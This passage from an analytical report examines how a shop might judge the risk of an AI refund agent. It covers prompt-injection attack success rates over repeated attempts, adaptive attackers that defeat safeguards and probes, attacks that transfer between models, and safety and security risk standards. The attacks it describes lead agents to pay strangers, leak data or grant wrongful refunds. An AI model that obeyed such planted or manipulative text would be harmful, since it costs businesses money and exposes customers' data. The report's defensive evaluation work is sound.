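The average is still a reasonable guide when people gain little from each successful manipulation. If every wrongful refund were worth 5 euros instead of 200, the 600 refunds a month in the earlier example would cost 3,000 euros, and fewer people would bother. The journalists emptied a snack cabinet for fun, and its owners could easily afford the loss, but the same weakness in an agent that sold electronics would have cost much more.

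Traceable accounts help if the shop notices the failure. If it detects each wrongful refund at once and closes the account, the 200 people who share the wording get one refund each, and the shop loses 40,000 euros instead of 120,000. It could demand the money back, as Chase did from its customers, but a lawsuit over 200 euros usually costs more than it recovers. Closing accounts offers no protection if people can freely open new ones. On Instagram, the account that the attacker took belonged to the victim, so the name on it didn't help find the attacker.

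The few people who exploit an agent also matter less when the shop can undo what the agent did. The British owner could cancel the order because the goods had not left, and the newsroom returned a games console that its agent had bought. But once a stranger has read the private messages in a stolen account, nobody can undo that. A refund falls in between, because the shop may get the money back but will have to argue for it.

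The law may also limit what a shop can undo. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discounted fare. Hinojosa argues that businesses should stand by their chatbots' promises, because customers can't tell which promises the business has authorised. That argument depends on the customer having reasonably relied on the promise, so it is stronger for the misinformed passenger than for someone who spends an hour pushing a discount up to 80%. But a shop would need good records of its conversations to show the difference.

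The objection is weakest when applied to planted text, because it depends on the number of dishonest users, and here every user may be honest. Each honest customer whose agent reads the text gives the outsider another chance to succeed. If the shop's honest traffic doubles and the agent reads the planted review in the same share of visits, the expected number of failures doubles.

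## Attack success on one attempt and on many

The shop can't judge from a clean record with honest customers how its agent would cope with someone who keeps trying to make it fail. Testers measure this with the attack success rate at k attempts, which is the share of attack goals achieved at least once within k attempts. One goal might be to make the agent pay a stranger, another to make it send out a private file. At one attempt per goal, the rate is the share of attacks that work the first time, while at 200 it also includes goals the attacker reaches after as many as 199 failures.

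Some developers publish these rates in a system card, a document released with a model that describes its abilities and safety tests. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. The benchmark has 37 scenarios in which attackers plant text to make an agent do lasting harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money. Gray Swan chose 1,804 attacks from its public contests, favouring those that worked against several models.

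Against Fable 5.1, attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. The figures for Claude Opus 5 were 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 8.5% within 15 attempts for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, on a nearly identical set of 1,810 attacks. OpenAI tested with its safeguards on, while Anthropic tested without its safeguards specific to prompt injection, so any bias in the comparison probably favours OpenAI. Both companies released newer versions in November 2026, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

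Fable 5.1's result comes from five successful attacks in 7,124 runs. If the runs were independent, the true one-attempt rate on this benchmark could plausibly be between 0.02% and 0.16%.

OpenAI also reports an average per query, using its own automated attacker. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of queries containing planted instructions, up from 96.23%. The remaining 0.21% is 21 times the refund shop's limit of 1 in 10,000. If every query had that chance of success, an attacker would need about 330 queries to have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

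An attack's success also depends on its route. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attacked directly through the chat, but failed more often when the attack came through tools and outside content. Zheng and colleagues found the reverse for Gemini 3 Flash in their in-store tasks.

### Why the one-attempt rate is not enough

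If q(g) is the chance that one attempt achieves goal g, and the attempts are independent, then

attack success rate at k attempts = average over all goals g of 1 − (1 − q(g))^k.

This is the earlier formula for repeated attempts, averaged over goals. Two agents can have the same attack success rate at one attempt and very different rates at 200. Suppose a test has 100 goals, and attackers always achieve one of them and never achieve the other 99. The rate is 1% at both one attempt and 200. If each goal instead has a 1% chance of being achieved per attempt, the rate is still 1% at one attempt but rises to 87% at 200.

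Real models fall in between. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. For Claude Opus 4.6, the technology news site VentureBeat quotes a test in which the agent used a graphical interface, clicking and typing as a person would. The last column of the table shows what the attack success rate would be if every attempt at every goal had the same independent chance of success.

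| Model and test | One attempt | Many attempts, measured | Many attempts, if all were alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10; 63% at 100 | 38% at 10; 99% at 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 | almost 100% at 200 |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 Gray Swan benchmark | 0.6% | 6.5% at 15 | 9% at 15 |

The measured rates start close to those in the last column and then lag behind them, because attacks achieve the easy goals early and the hard ones remain. If each attempt against Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, 24 attempts would give a 99% chance of at least one success, but more than a fifth of the goals had still not been achieved after 200 attempts.

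The Opus 4.6 percentages are consistent with attacks succeeding on 11 of 14 tasks. Anthropic's later tests of this kind had 14 tasks, and if the earlier test did too, no attack succeeded on the other three. With safeguards, the success rate at 200 attempts was 57.1%, or eight tasks, so the safeguards protected three more. On the 11 tasks where attacks succeeded without safeguards, the average chance of success per attempt must have been closer to 23%, which gives an attacker about an even chance of succeeding within three tries.

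The shop needs to know which group its one task, refunds, belongs to, and it can't learn that from a figure of 78.6%. Even a task that survived 200 attempts may still be vulnerable to other attacks, since the attacker may have kept trying variations of one bad idea.

Repeating identical text removes that uncertainty. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which tested an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the testers made each attack 25 times instead of once, average success rose from 57% to 80%. The attacker learned nothing between attempts, so the increase came from inputs that work only some of the time. A tester who ran each attack once would have marked some of those inputs as harmless.

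Newer models have become much better at resisting attacks in tests on graphical interfaces. In Anthropic's test of Fable 5.1, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 tasks and succeeded twice in 2,800, once in each of two tasks. Against Opus 5 it succeeded five times, all in the same task. Opus 5 therefore did worse per attempt but better per task, though Anthropic rightly treats the difference as noise. Someone who wants to reuse an attack may find five successes in one task more useful than two in different tasks.

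### The same models under a stronger attacker

An attacker needs fewer attempts to succeed when it is better at choosing them. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, improves its attacks by learning from how models respond. In the first of two coding tests, Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 tasks against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against newer ones, with 200 attempts per task. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer, on more varied attacks, and repeated the test on the same 40 tasks. Anthropic published both sets of results. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of tasks with at least one success. All the models used thinking, meaning they reasoned in writing before acting.

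| Model | First attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

The attacker's success rate against Opus 5 rose 34-fold, although the model and the tasks stayed the same. A company choosing between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 based on the first attacker's results would have picked Opus 5, but the stronger attacker succeeded far more often against Opus 5 than against Fable 5.1.

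The probes in the last column check what a tool returns before the model acts on it. They cut the success rate per attempt against Opus 5 to a fifth, but the attacker succeeded at least once in every task. On average, it needed five to six attempts per success instead of about one. That extra effort may deter some attackers and gives the operator more chances to notice them. But where one success does lasting harm, as with the shop's customer list, the probes would have helped little against an attacker with 200 free attempts.

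Other researchers have also found that success rates depend on the attacker. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported success rates near zero. CAISI's testers raised the success rate on their agent from 11% with the best existing attack to 81% with a new one.

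Adaptive attacks can also show progress if testers keep the attack method the same. SecurityWeek describes an adaptive attack by Google DeepMind's testers, who tried attacks on a model, discarded the failures and developed the promising ones. In an email scenario, this method succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. The difference hardly matters to an attacker who can try twice, but the newer model was clearly harder to break.

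### What a zero covers

VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in a constrained coding setting. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the success rate per attempt, but only if future attempts resemble those 200, and an attacker has no reason to imitate attempts that failed. Such a bound can quickly lose its value when the attacks improve. Against Sonnet 5, the first version of Shade failed completely on 33 of the 40 coding tasks, while the stronger version failed completely on only four.

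An attack success rate of zero can also result from using attacks developed against a different target. In Anthropic's browser test, testers developed attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and then used them on newer models in 110 simulated environments, ten times in each. Against Fable 5.1, 29 of the 1,100 attempts worked without safeguards, and none worked with auto mode, which combines probes with a check on the agent's actions. This is good evidence that auto mode stops those attacks, but much weaker evidence that it would stop an attacker who practises against it, because none of these attacks were developed against auto mode.

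There are also fewer independent cases than attempts. The 29 successes came from only ten environments, whereas 29 successes spread at random would have covered about 26. No attack succeeded with auto mode. If each environment counts as one case, that result puts an upper bound of about 2.7% on the share of similar environments in which these attacks would work. Using all 1,100 attempts would lower the bound to 0.27%, but that counts the same evidence up to ten times.

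The security company PromptArmor says in *FrontierBreach* that its benchmark is the only known one on which attacks have succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses that others missed. If it is right, every earlier attack success rate of zero for that model reflected the attacks used in those benchmarks, and any buyer who treated it as a property of the model was mistaken.

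### Attacks that work on more than one model

Many of the attacks in these benchmarks come from public contests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Gray Swan competition to attack 22 agents. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, of which about 62,000, or 3.4%, succeeded, and every agent was broken at least once. A company that looked only at the average success rate might have thought that some agents had resisted every attack.

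Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) organised a second contest, focused on planted text, at Gray Swan with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the American and British government testing institutes. Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and again no model withstood them all. Participants had to make the agent act wrongly without the user noticing, which matters because a shop can't block an attack that nobody notices.

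Many successful attacks also work on models that their inventors never tried, which researchers call transfer. Zou and colleagues found that attacks transferred readily between models and between tasks. Gray Swan could even select attacks for its benchmark by how widely they transferred. So the customers in the refund example who share a wording that works may have found it at another shop, whose agent runs on a different company's model.

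Replacing the model gives only partial protection. The attacks that testers had developed against Opus 4.7 still succeeded in 6.04% of attempts on Fable 5, 2.64% on Fable 5.1 and 2.09% on Opus 5, all without safeguards. On Sonnet 5 they succeeded in 0.28%. Because the success rate varies so much between models, a shop that changes model should replay every attack that worked on the previous one. Replaying them takes little effort, and if any still succeeds, the shop knows immediately that the change hasn't removed the problem.

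A good result against attacks made for other models is weaker evidence. Anthropic's benchmark comparison omits models that were targets in the contests, because participants often tailored their attacks to those models, making them look worse than the rest. The remaining models have therefore faced only attacks made for others. On the benchmark's coding scenarios, attackers had a 0.3% chance of success against Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts. The stronger version of Shade, which had practised on its test tasks, succeeded within 200 attempts in 38 of 40 coding tasks. The two results differ in tasks, number of attempts and the attacker's preparation, but the gap is too large for the shop to rely on the 0.3% figure alone.

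### How far the tests resemble real use

People who enter attack contests are unusually skilled and persistent. In the 2026 contest they made nearly 600 attacks each on average, and few customers would try that many times to get a refund. The 3.4% from the 2025 contest therefore can't be used to predict what happens in a shop. It also depends on the contest's rules, since participants who find one working attack may keep submitting variations of it for points. But customers don't need that skill or persistence if they only copy wording that someone else has shared.

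Test tasks are also artificial. Anthropic chose its browser environments so that the model always encounters the attack. In live use the model often won't encounter one, so a shop has to multiply the success rate by the share of conversations in which its agent reads the planted text. Anthropic adds that Shade trained on the same tasks it was tested on, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the target deployment and risks detection with each attempt.

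This objection is reasonable for an agent that works only inside a company, where an outsider may get one or two attempts at a target they have never seen. It is much weaker for a refund chat, where anyone can practise on the real agent and most failed attempts will look like ordinary customer complaints.

A third objection is that tests of a bare model leave out the controls that an organisation puts around it. In a May 2026 browser test of Claude Opus 4.8, reported by VentureBeat, attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. A company that relied on the first figure might reject an agent that was good enough with safeguards.

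But the components around a model can also make an agent easier to attack. Fable 5.1 has a filter against misuse for hacking, which hands some requests to the older Opus 4.8. In the first coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response, and all the successful attacks were on it. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, or on the 2,826 it answered in the test with the stronger attacker. These may have been the easier cases, since the filter had let them pass. Still, the filter had evidently made the agent more vulnerable to attack, and testing Fable 5.1 alone would not have revealed this.

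Attack success also depends on the model's settings. In the graphical-interface test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.18% of attempts when the model used thinking and 3.57% when it didn't. In earlier system cards, Gray Swan had mislabelled some runs as being without thinking when the models had used it. Anyone who switched thinking off because of those figures, perhaps to save money, would have been relying on a test of a different configuration.

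Fixed sets of attacks tend to make defences look stronger than they are, as Nasr and colleagues complain in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Developers can train against known attacks, and attackers can use others. VentureBeat criticises OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 because its only prompt-injection figure, a robustness score of 0.963, came from known attacks on one kind of connection to outside services. OpenAI dropped two such tests for GPT-6 Astra because recent models do so well on them that the results no longer distinguish between models.

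A fixed set of attacks can also make a comparison between models misleading. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on stored attempts to obtain harmful help, which attacker models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that those earlier models naturally did worse, so the improvement reflects both any real gain and the fact that nobody wrote the attacks for the new model. OpenAI partly addressed this by taking half of the attacks from an attacker model that it had not used in training. That tests whether the training works on unfamiliar attacks, but not what an attacker could do by studying the new model.

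### Results that bear on releasing the refund agent

The shop can use published results to rule models out. If attackers regularly break a model within ten attempts on several benchmarks, the shop would need strong reasons to let that model pay out money. The shop should give little weight to small differences between models, because the stronger attacker reversed the ranking of Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. It should compare only figures measured with the same attacks, number of attempts and safeguards.

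To decide on release, the shop needs to test its own agent with its real tools, filters and settings. Suppose testers make 200 adaptive attempts to get an undeserved refund and succeed three times. That 1.5% rate doesn't predict the shop's losses, because it depends on how good the testers were and when they started to succeed. The three successful conversations are more useful because the testers can rerun each of them 100 times. If one works 30 times, the shop has found a wording with a success rate of about 30% and can calculate the loss for any number of customers who might use it.

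The same 200 attempts can show whether a control is worth having. The testers should first replay the successful conversations with the control switched on, which takes minutes, and then let the attacker adapt to it. If the success rate falls on replay but recovers after another hour of attempts, the control has delayed the attacker by an hour. If the testers reach the goal as reliably as before but need five times as many attempts, a limit on attempts per customer that would have been too loose without the control may now be strict enough to stop attacks.

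## How safety and security standards accept risk

After the shop's testers have run 30,000 honest conversations with the refund agent and also attacked it, the shop still has to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Safety and security engineers follow separate written procedures for such decisions. Both groups consider how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do, but they estimate the likelihood from different sources and reopen the decision for different reasons.

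### The safety procedure

International safety standards follow ISO/IEC Guide 51, which tells the committees that write them how to deal with safety. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* sets out its steps:

1. Identify the hazards, meaning the potential sources of harm.
2. For each hazard, estimate how often it will occur, how bad the harm could be, and how likely that harm is to follow.
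3. Compare the resulting risk with the acceptable level.
4. If the risk is too high, redesign the system or add safety functions, such as a valve that closes when a reactor gets too hot.

Ideally, the second step would give the expected loss, which is the cost of each possible outcome times its probability, added up. Engineers rarely know all those probabilities, so they assume the worst outcome:

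estimated risk = frequency of the hazard × chance that the worst harm follows × size of the worst harm.

This approach is cautious about severity but not about frequency, which is often estimated from experience. The shop originally argued in the same way, comparing at most ten wrongful refunds a month, at 200 euros each, with what it can afford. These standards cover injury and damage to property or the environment, so the shop would be borrowing their method rather than complying with them.

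The best-known standard of this kind is IEC 61508, which covers safety systems that depend on electronics and software. It requires analysts to determine the hazards under all "reasonably foreseeable" circumstances, including faults, misuse, and malevolent or unauthorised action. If they find that an attack is foreseeable, they should analyse the security threats, and if they find threats, they should analyse the system's vulnerabilities and specify security requirements. These later steps are only recommendations, because the standard uses "should" for them rather than "shall", which marks a requirement. Analysts therefore have to consider attackers as a cause of hazards, but they don't have to work out what those attackers could do.

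IEC 61508 doesn't cover requirements for security policies and services. Its notes refer analysts to IEC 62443, a series on the security of industrial control systems that also defines graded security levels. Ladkin concludes that IEC 61508 requires no specific action that would make a system more secure. IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants, does require a security risk assessment, which must also cover operation and maintenance. A note adds that the company running the plant, rather than the supplier, typically has the information needed for this assessment. Similarly, the developer of an AI model doesn't know how much money the shop lets its agent pay out or which pages the agent reads.

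Ladkin points out that attackers can also stop safety functions from working. This undermines a common way of calculating how much a second check reduces risk. Suppose a second model reviews every refund and catches 49 of every 50 that the agent wrongly approves. If the two models make their mistakes independently, the failure rate drops from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500,000, or one wrongful refund every five months. But a customer can search for a wording that gets past both models.

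### Keeping the two analyses consistent

One team may use IEC 61508 to estimate the risk of accidents while another uses a different standard to assess attacks. *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), the IEC technical report IEC TR 63069, gives guidance on using IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together. It keeps safety and security as separate domains, each with its own people and activities, but treats their risk assessments as parts of one higher-level assessment. It also covers trade-offs between safety and security. The two teams need to be careful with the words "safety", "security" and "risk", which can mean different things in the two sets of standards.

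The report's most useful idea for the shop is the "security environment", an area where all relevant security measures are in place and effective. Inside it, safety engineers have some reason to keep using past failure rates, because the measures keep out people who would choose harmful inputs. If a measure stops working, the engineers no longer have that reason.

A chemical plant can create such an area by locking the control room and keeping its controllers off the internet, because strangers don't need access to either. A shop's refund chat has to be open to strangers, and the shop can't keep manipulative customers out without also shutting out honest ones, because both type into the same box. The nearest equivalent is the payment system behind the agent, where the shop can restrict which of the agent's instructions take effect.

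Johnson (2020), in *Assuring Safety and Security*, proposes that the two disciplines stay separate but exchange information at fixed points. Johnson lists inadequate processes for accepting risk and unclear responsibilities among the obstacles to coordination. In the shop, a security tester who finds a wording that gets refunds has to tell whoever relied on the 1 in 10,000 figure, because that person assumed nobody had such a wording. If the testers report only to the software team, the approval may stand for months after that assumption has become false.

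### The security procedure

ISO/IEC 27005 is the main international guidance on managing information security risk. Its current edition, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), describes a cycle that an organisation can repeat in whole or in part.

The organisation first describes its situation and sets risk criteria, the standards it will use to judge each risk. The shop already has one criterion, the limit of 1 failure in 10,000 conversations. It could add a maximum loss per month and a separate rule for leaks of customer data.

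Next, the organisation identifies risk scenarios, which are sequences or combinations of events that lead from an initial cause to an unwanted consequence. The cause may be technical, environmental or human, and ISO/IEC specifies that a human source can be intentional. An honest customer who confuses two parcels therefore belongs in a different scenario from one who keeps rewording a request until the agent pays, even if the agent makes the same wrong payment. In a third scenario, an outsider plants text in a product review, and the agent sends an honest customer's refund to a stranger's account. A single failure rate combines all three scenarios. The organisation also names a risk owner.

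The assessors then estimate the consequences and likelihood of each scenario. ISO/IEC defines likelihood as the chance of something happening and lets assessors determine it objectively or subjectively, in words or in numbers. The shop can therefore record a judgement that some customers will try to cheat the agent within weeks of its launch, even though an archive of conversations from before the launch could not have provided that estimate.

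After comparing the risks with its criteria, the organisation reaches the first of two decision points, where it decides whether it knows enough to choose suitable measures. If it doesn't, it repeats the assessment, perhaps with a different scope or more expertise. The 30,000 clean runs aren't enough for the scenario in which customers manipulate the agent, so the shop would have to commission an adversarial test before continuing.

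The shop then treats the risk. It can avoid the risk by not letting the agent pay refunds, or remove a source of risk by not letting the agent read reviews. It can also make a failure less likely or less costly, share the loss with an insurer, or knowingly keep the risk. ISO/IEC cautions that a control may not work as intended and that treatment can create new risks. Anthropic's misuse filter created one by passing requests to an older and more vulnerable model.

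At the second decision point, the organisation asks whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the organisation treats the risk further or reassesses it. If it is, the risk owners approve the plan and accept the residual risk. ISO/IEC notes that residual risk can include risks nobody has identified, so the owner of the refund risk would be accepting the risk from wordings that testers missed as well as from those they found.

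Accepted risks remain subject to monitoring and review. The 2022 edition describes keeping a risk as "temporary acceptance", adding the word "temporary" to an older definition. Reviews follow two cycles. In the strategic cycle, which runs at longer intervals or after major changes, the organisation reconsiders what it has to protect and who might threaten it. In the shorter operational cycle, it updates individual scenarios and their treatment. The shop might review the agent's permissions once a year and check suspicious conversations and newly published attacks every week.

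The 2022 edition also gives each activity a trigger, such as a change inside or outside the organisation. The earlier edition, ISO/IEC (2018), described each activity's inputs and outputs but had no entry for what should start it.

### Judging how likely an attack is

ISO/IEC's definition of likelihood leaves assessors a lot of freedom. NIST, the American standards agency, gives more definite guidance in its 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, which it wrote for federal bodies but also recommends to companies. The guide uses different evidence for accidents than for attacks.

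Assessors estimate the likelihood of accidents from historical evidence and other data. On NIST's sample scale, an error or act of nature has a very high likelihood if it happens more than 100 times a year and a very low one if it happens less than once in ten years. For attacks, assessors consider the adversary's intent, capability and choice of targets, then rate the likelihood that the adversary will begin an attack on a scale from "highly unlikely" to "almost certain", which includes no frequencies. They also score the likelihood that the attack will do harm once it has begun, and combine the two scores. NIST describes the result as a score based on evidence, experience and expert judgement, not a likelihood in the strict statistical sense.

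An adversary's capability matters relative to what an attack requires. NIST doesn't expect adversaries to start an attack that they know is beyond them or that they expect to gain nothing from. Once a wording that works on the refund agent is public, an attack requires almost nothing, so the shop should raise its score even though neither the agent nor the average customer has changed.

The shop's own defences can also change the score. When adversaries notice a safeguard, they may wait, pick a weaker target, add resources or switch methods, which NIST calls "threat shifting". If the shop limits refund conversations to three per customer per month, an assessor who simply lowers the refund score would overlook that some people may open more accounts and others may try to get store credit instead.

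At the shop's limit, honest customers cause the refund agent to fail ten times a month, or 120 times a year, which NIST's scales rate as a very high likelihood. Attackers are almost certain to try manipulating the agent, so deliberate manipulation gets the top score for initiation too. The likelihood scores therefore don't distinguish a tolerable nuisance from a serious problem, but the impact scores do if the shop adds up the losses. NIST lets assessors treat repeated harm as one event with a cumulative impact. One wrongful refund costs 200 euros, so a shared wording that produces 600 of them is an event that costs 120,000 euros.

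### The procedures compared

The table compares how the two procedures typically work, though individual standards and companies vary.

| | Safety procedure | Security procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Faults, wear and human error; IEC 61508 adds foreseeable malevolent action | Accidents, and people who intend to cause the failure |
| Evidence | Operating history and tests on representative inputs | Adversarial tests, known vulnerabilities, incidents and judgements about attackers |
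| Unit of likelihood | Failures per hour, per year or per use | Often a grade such as "high" for a stated period; numbers are allowed |
| Who accepts | The operator, often within limits set by a regulator | The risk owner, using the organisation's own criteria |
| How long acceptance lasts | Usually until the system or its use changes, or until a planned review | Until the next review, or for a shorter agreed period |
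| What reopens it | A modification, an accident or more failures than expected | The same events, and also a new attack, a newly found weakness or a change in who might attack |

The procedures are more alike in how they treat consequences. In *EC 61508 and cybersecurity*, a discussion among safety engineers, Bishop (2015) agreed with Ladkin that engineers can trace an event's effects in the same way whether it was random or deliberate. But Bishop added that the list of possible causes is fairly static in safety, while in security people keep inventing new attacks on the same system. The likelihood of random causes is also relatively constant, whereas the likelihood of deliberate ones varies and is hard to quantify. Experts disagree about whether it makes sense to assign a probability to a deliberate attack.

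The shop can therefore use a single analysis of what happens after the agent approves a wrongful refund. Whatever caused the approval, the money leaves by the same route and the accounts department has the same chance of noticing. Only the analysis of how the agent comes to fail needs two versions.

### The refund agent under both procedures

Suppose the shop first follows the safety procedure on the assumption that its customers are honest. The hazard is a wrongful refund, and the expected loss is within the shop's budget, so the shop deploys the agent.

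Under the wording of IEC 61508, though, the shop should also analyse the threats, because customers already cheat shops and malevolent action is therefore plainly foreseeable. The safety procedure then leads to the security procedure. An organisation that approves an agent on its failure rate alone has skipped a step that the safety standard recommends.

Under the security procedure, the shop waits to decide on release until testers have attacked the agent. Suppose they find a wording that works 30% of the time. A safety engineer with a limited budget would still fix the confusion over parcels first, because honest customers run into it far more often, while a security engineer would start with the wording. The two procedures therefore lead to different repair priorities as well as different release decisions.

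The risk owner accepts a rate of up to 1 in 10,000 under the safety procedure, but a list of scenarios, each with its treatment and remaining risk, under the security procedure. The entry for manipulation might record that testers spent 40 hours without finding another wording that works, that the shop will review the matter in three months, and that the acceptance ends at once if a working wording appears online.

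Suppose somebody posts a wording that gets wrongful refunds a month after release. Nothing in the original safety estimate has changed. If the shop waits for its monthly count of failures, it may not learn of the problem until after 600 wrongful refunds. It can act before many customers have tried the wording if it treats the post as a reason to reopen the decision to accept the risk.

For some agents, the two procedures would give similar answers. Suppose the shop has another agent that only sorts the shop's stock records, reads nothing written by outsiders, and cannot pay or send anything. An employee could still misuse it, but few people could reach it and they would gain little. The shop could reasonably rely on this agent's failure rate and spend its testers' time on the refund agent.

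### How a security assessment can repeat the mistake

The shop could adopt ISO/IEC 27005 and still accept the agent for the wrong reason. The standard expresses the level of risk as a combination of consequences and likelihood, and the likelihood may be a frequency over a given period. An assessor could enter 1 in 10,000 as the likelihood for every scenario, multiply it by 200 euros, and repeat the original error in the risk register. The error would be harder to spot there because the register would have a line for dishonest customers.

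NIST's method can go wrong in a similar way. NIST rates an attack as very unlikely to do harm if assessors have identified no vulnerability to it. If the shop has tested only honest conversations, it has identified no vulnerability, so it would combine a very high chance that someone tries an attack with a very low chance that the attempt does harm. NIST's sample table rates that combination as low, even though the shop has not tested any attacks. The estimated chance of harm is useful only if competent people have looked for a weakness, so the assessment should state who looked, for how long and with what access.

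The outcome also depends on how assessors combine the scores. NIST suggests several rules and lets organisations write their own. With the same two scores, taking the higher gives "very high", taking the lower gives "very low", and an equally weighted average gives "moderate". NIST requires organisations to make their rule explicit, so a risk owner can at least see that the rule determined the result.

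For very uncertain attacks, NIST describes approaches that range from assuming the attack is certain to happen in the foreseeable future to assuming that anything nobody has observed is unlikely. It is risky to assume that unobserved attacks are unlikely for a refund agent, since a new agent has no history of attacks. Assuming that an attack will happen is more sensible for a public chat that pays out money, but the shop still won't know how many attempts will succeed.

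Some of NIST's scales also fit spies and organised groups better than bargain hunters. A customer who copies a wording from a video would score near the bottom for capability, intent and targeting, because they have very limited expertise, aren't trying to undermine the business and may not care which shop it is. Yet 200 such customers could cost the shop 120,000 euros in a month. The assessors should therefore rate the scenario in which many people copy a wording, rather than the typical person in it.

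The standards don't supply an acceptable level of risk either. ISO/IEC stated in the 2018 edition that each organisation should define its own scales. An organisation could set a target level of risk and let senior managers exceed it in defined circumstances, or judge a risk by the ratio of expected profit to estimated risk. If the refund agent saved the shop 150,000 euros a month in wages, the shop's managers could accept a loss of 120,000 and still follow the guidance. That may be a sound business decision when the shop bears the whole loss, but it is much harder to defend for leaked addresses, because customers suffer the harm while the shop keeps the profit.

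A manager can also accept a risk because treating it is expensive. Under the 2018 edition of ISO/IEC 27005, managers must explicitly accept residual risk, especially when the organisation omits or postpones a control because of cost. They may also accept a risk on condition that someone reduces it within a set time. This would suit a shop that wants to launch an agent before Christmas and install a better payment check in January, provided that somebody switches the agent off if the check isn't in place by the end of the month. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27005*, a commentary for practitioners, notes that the 2022 edition describes treatment largely in terms of controls and barely mentions avoiding, sharing or accepting risk. Companies may therefore follow the guidance closely and still give little thought to accepting risk.

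Safety engineers continue to review systems after approving them. Operators of process plants compare how often their protection systems have to act with how often the analysis assumed they would. If Ladkin's reactor began to overheat every day instead of once a year, its operators would reopen the analysis whether or not they suspected an attacker. And not all security teams keep to their review dates.

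A safety review usually follows something that has happened to the system, such as a modification or an unexpected number of failures, while a security review can also follow something that has happened elsewhere. If a wording defeats another shop's agent, the risk owner has reason to test it on the refund agent the same day, even if that agent's record is perfect, because attacks often transfer between models. NIST's warning that any risk assessment's validity is "bounded in time" therefore applies even to an agent that hasn't changed and hasn't yet failed.

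## Whether a deliberate attack has a probability

The shop needs to enter in its risk register the likelihood that customers will manipulate the refund agent. It has 30,000 test runs for estimating honest mistakes but no comparable record of manipulation, and risk analysts disagree about whether a number for manipulation would mean anything. Much of the argument has been about terrorism, because the US Department of Homeland Security adopted methods that engineers had developed for nuclear reactor accidents.

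### Rating what is possible

Safety engineers define risk as a combination of probability and severity. Ladkin argues in *The Notion of Security Risk* that this definition is out of place in security. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Once an exploit exists, the harm it does depends on whether someone has the motive, skill and access to use it.
2. These are social facts, and they can change considerably while the system stays exactly as it was.
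3. An engineering concept should not depend on social facts that have little to do with engineering.
4. Engineers should therefore rate security risk by what is possible, not by what is probable.

He asks what the probability could be that someone with an exploit has just argued with a lover and wants to do damage.

Ladkin's own rating combines the severity of the hazard with the level the vulnerability has reached on his five-level scale. It also records whether the attack uses services open to everyone or changes the system from within, and whether a person has to trigger it. If someone posts wording that gets wrongful refunds, the rating immediately goes to the top level, no matter how many people have read the post.

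But the rating barely distinguishes between exploits. A wording that works 30% of the time and one that works 1% of the time would get the same entry, although the first costs the shop 30 times as much per attempt on average. Ladkin says it would help to classify exploits by how hard they are to carry out, but his formula doesn't account for this difficulty.

His second premise is also stronger than his third. In a shop with 100,000 conversations a month, the share of customers who try to cheat may stay steady for months, even though one person's mood is unpredictable. But the second premise is a good reason to expect that share to jump suddenly. The third is about which numbers belong in engineering, and a risk owner who has to set a budget needs an estimate whether or not it counts as engineering.

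### Probability as a description of knowledge

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*, start from a different idea of probability. They take it for granted that "all probabilities are conditional on our current state of knowledge". A probability then describes what the analyst knows, not a property of the valve or the terrorist. One analyst may not know whether a valve will stick, and another may not know whether a group will attack, but both can express their uncertainty as a number. Ezell and colleagues see "no fundamental difference" between the two cases. They use the formula

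risk = probability of attack × probability that the attack succeeds if it occurs × consequence of a successful attack.

The result is an expected loss, which they consider a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk. A department with limited money can use it to compare a very large number of possible protective measures.

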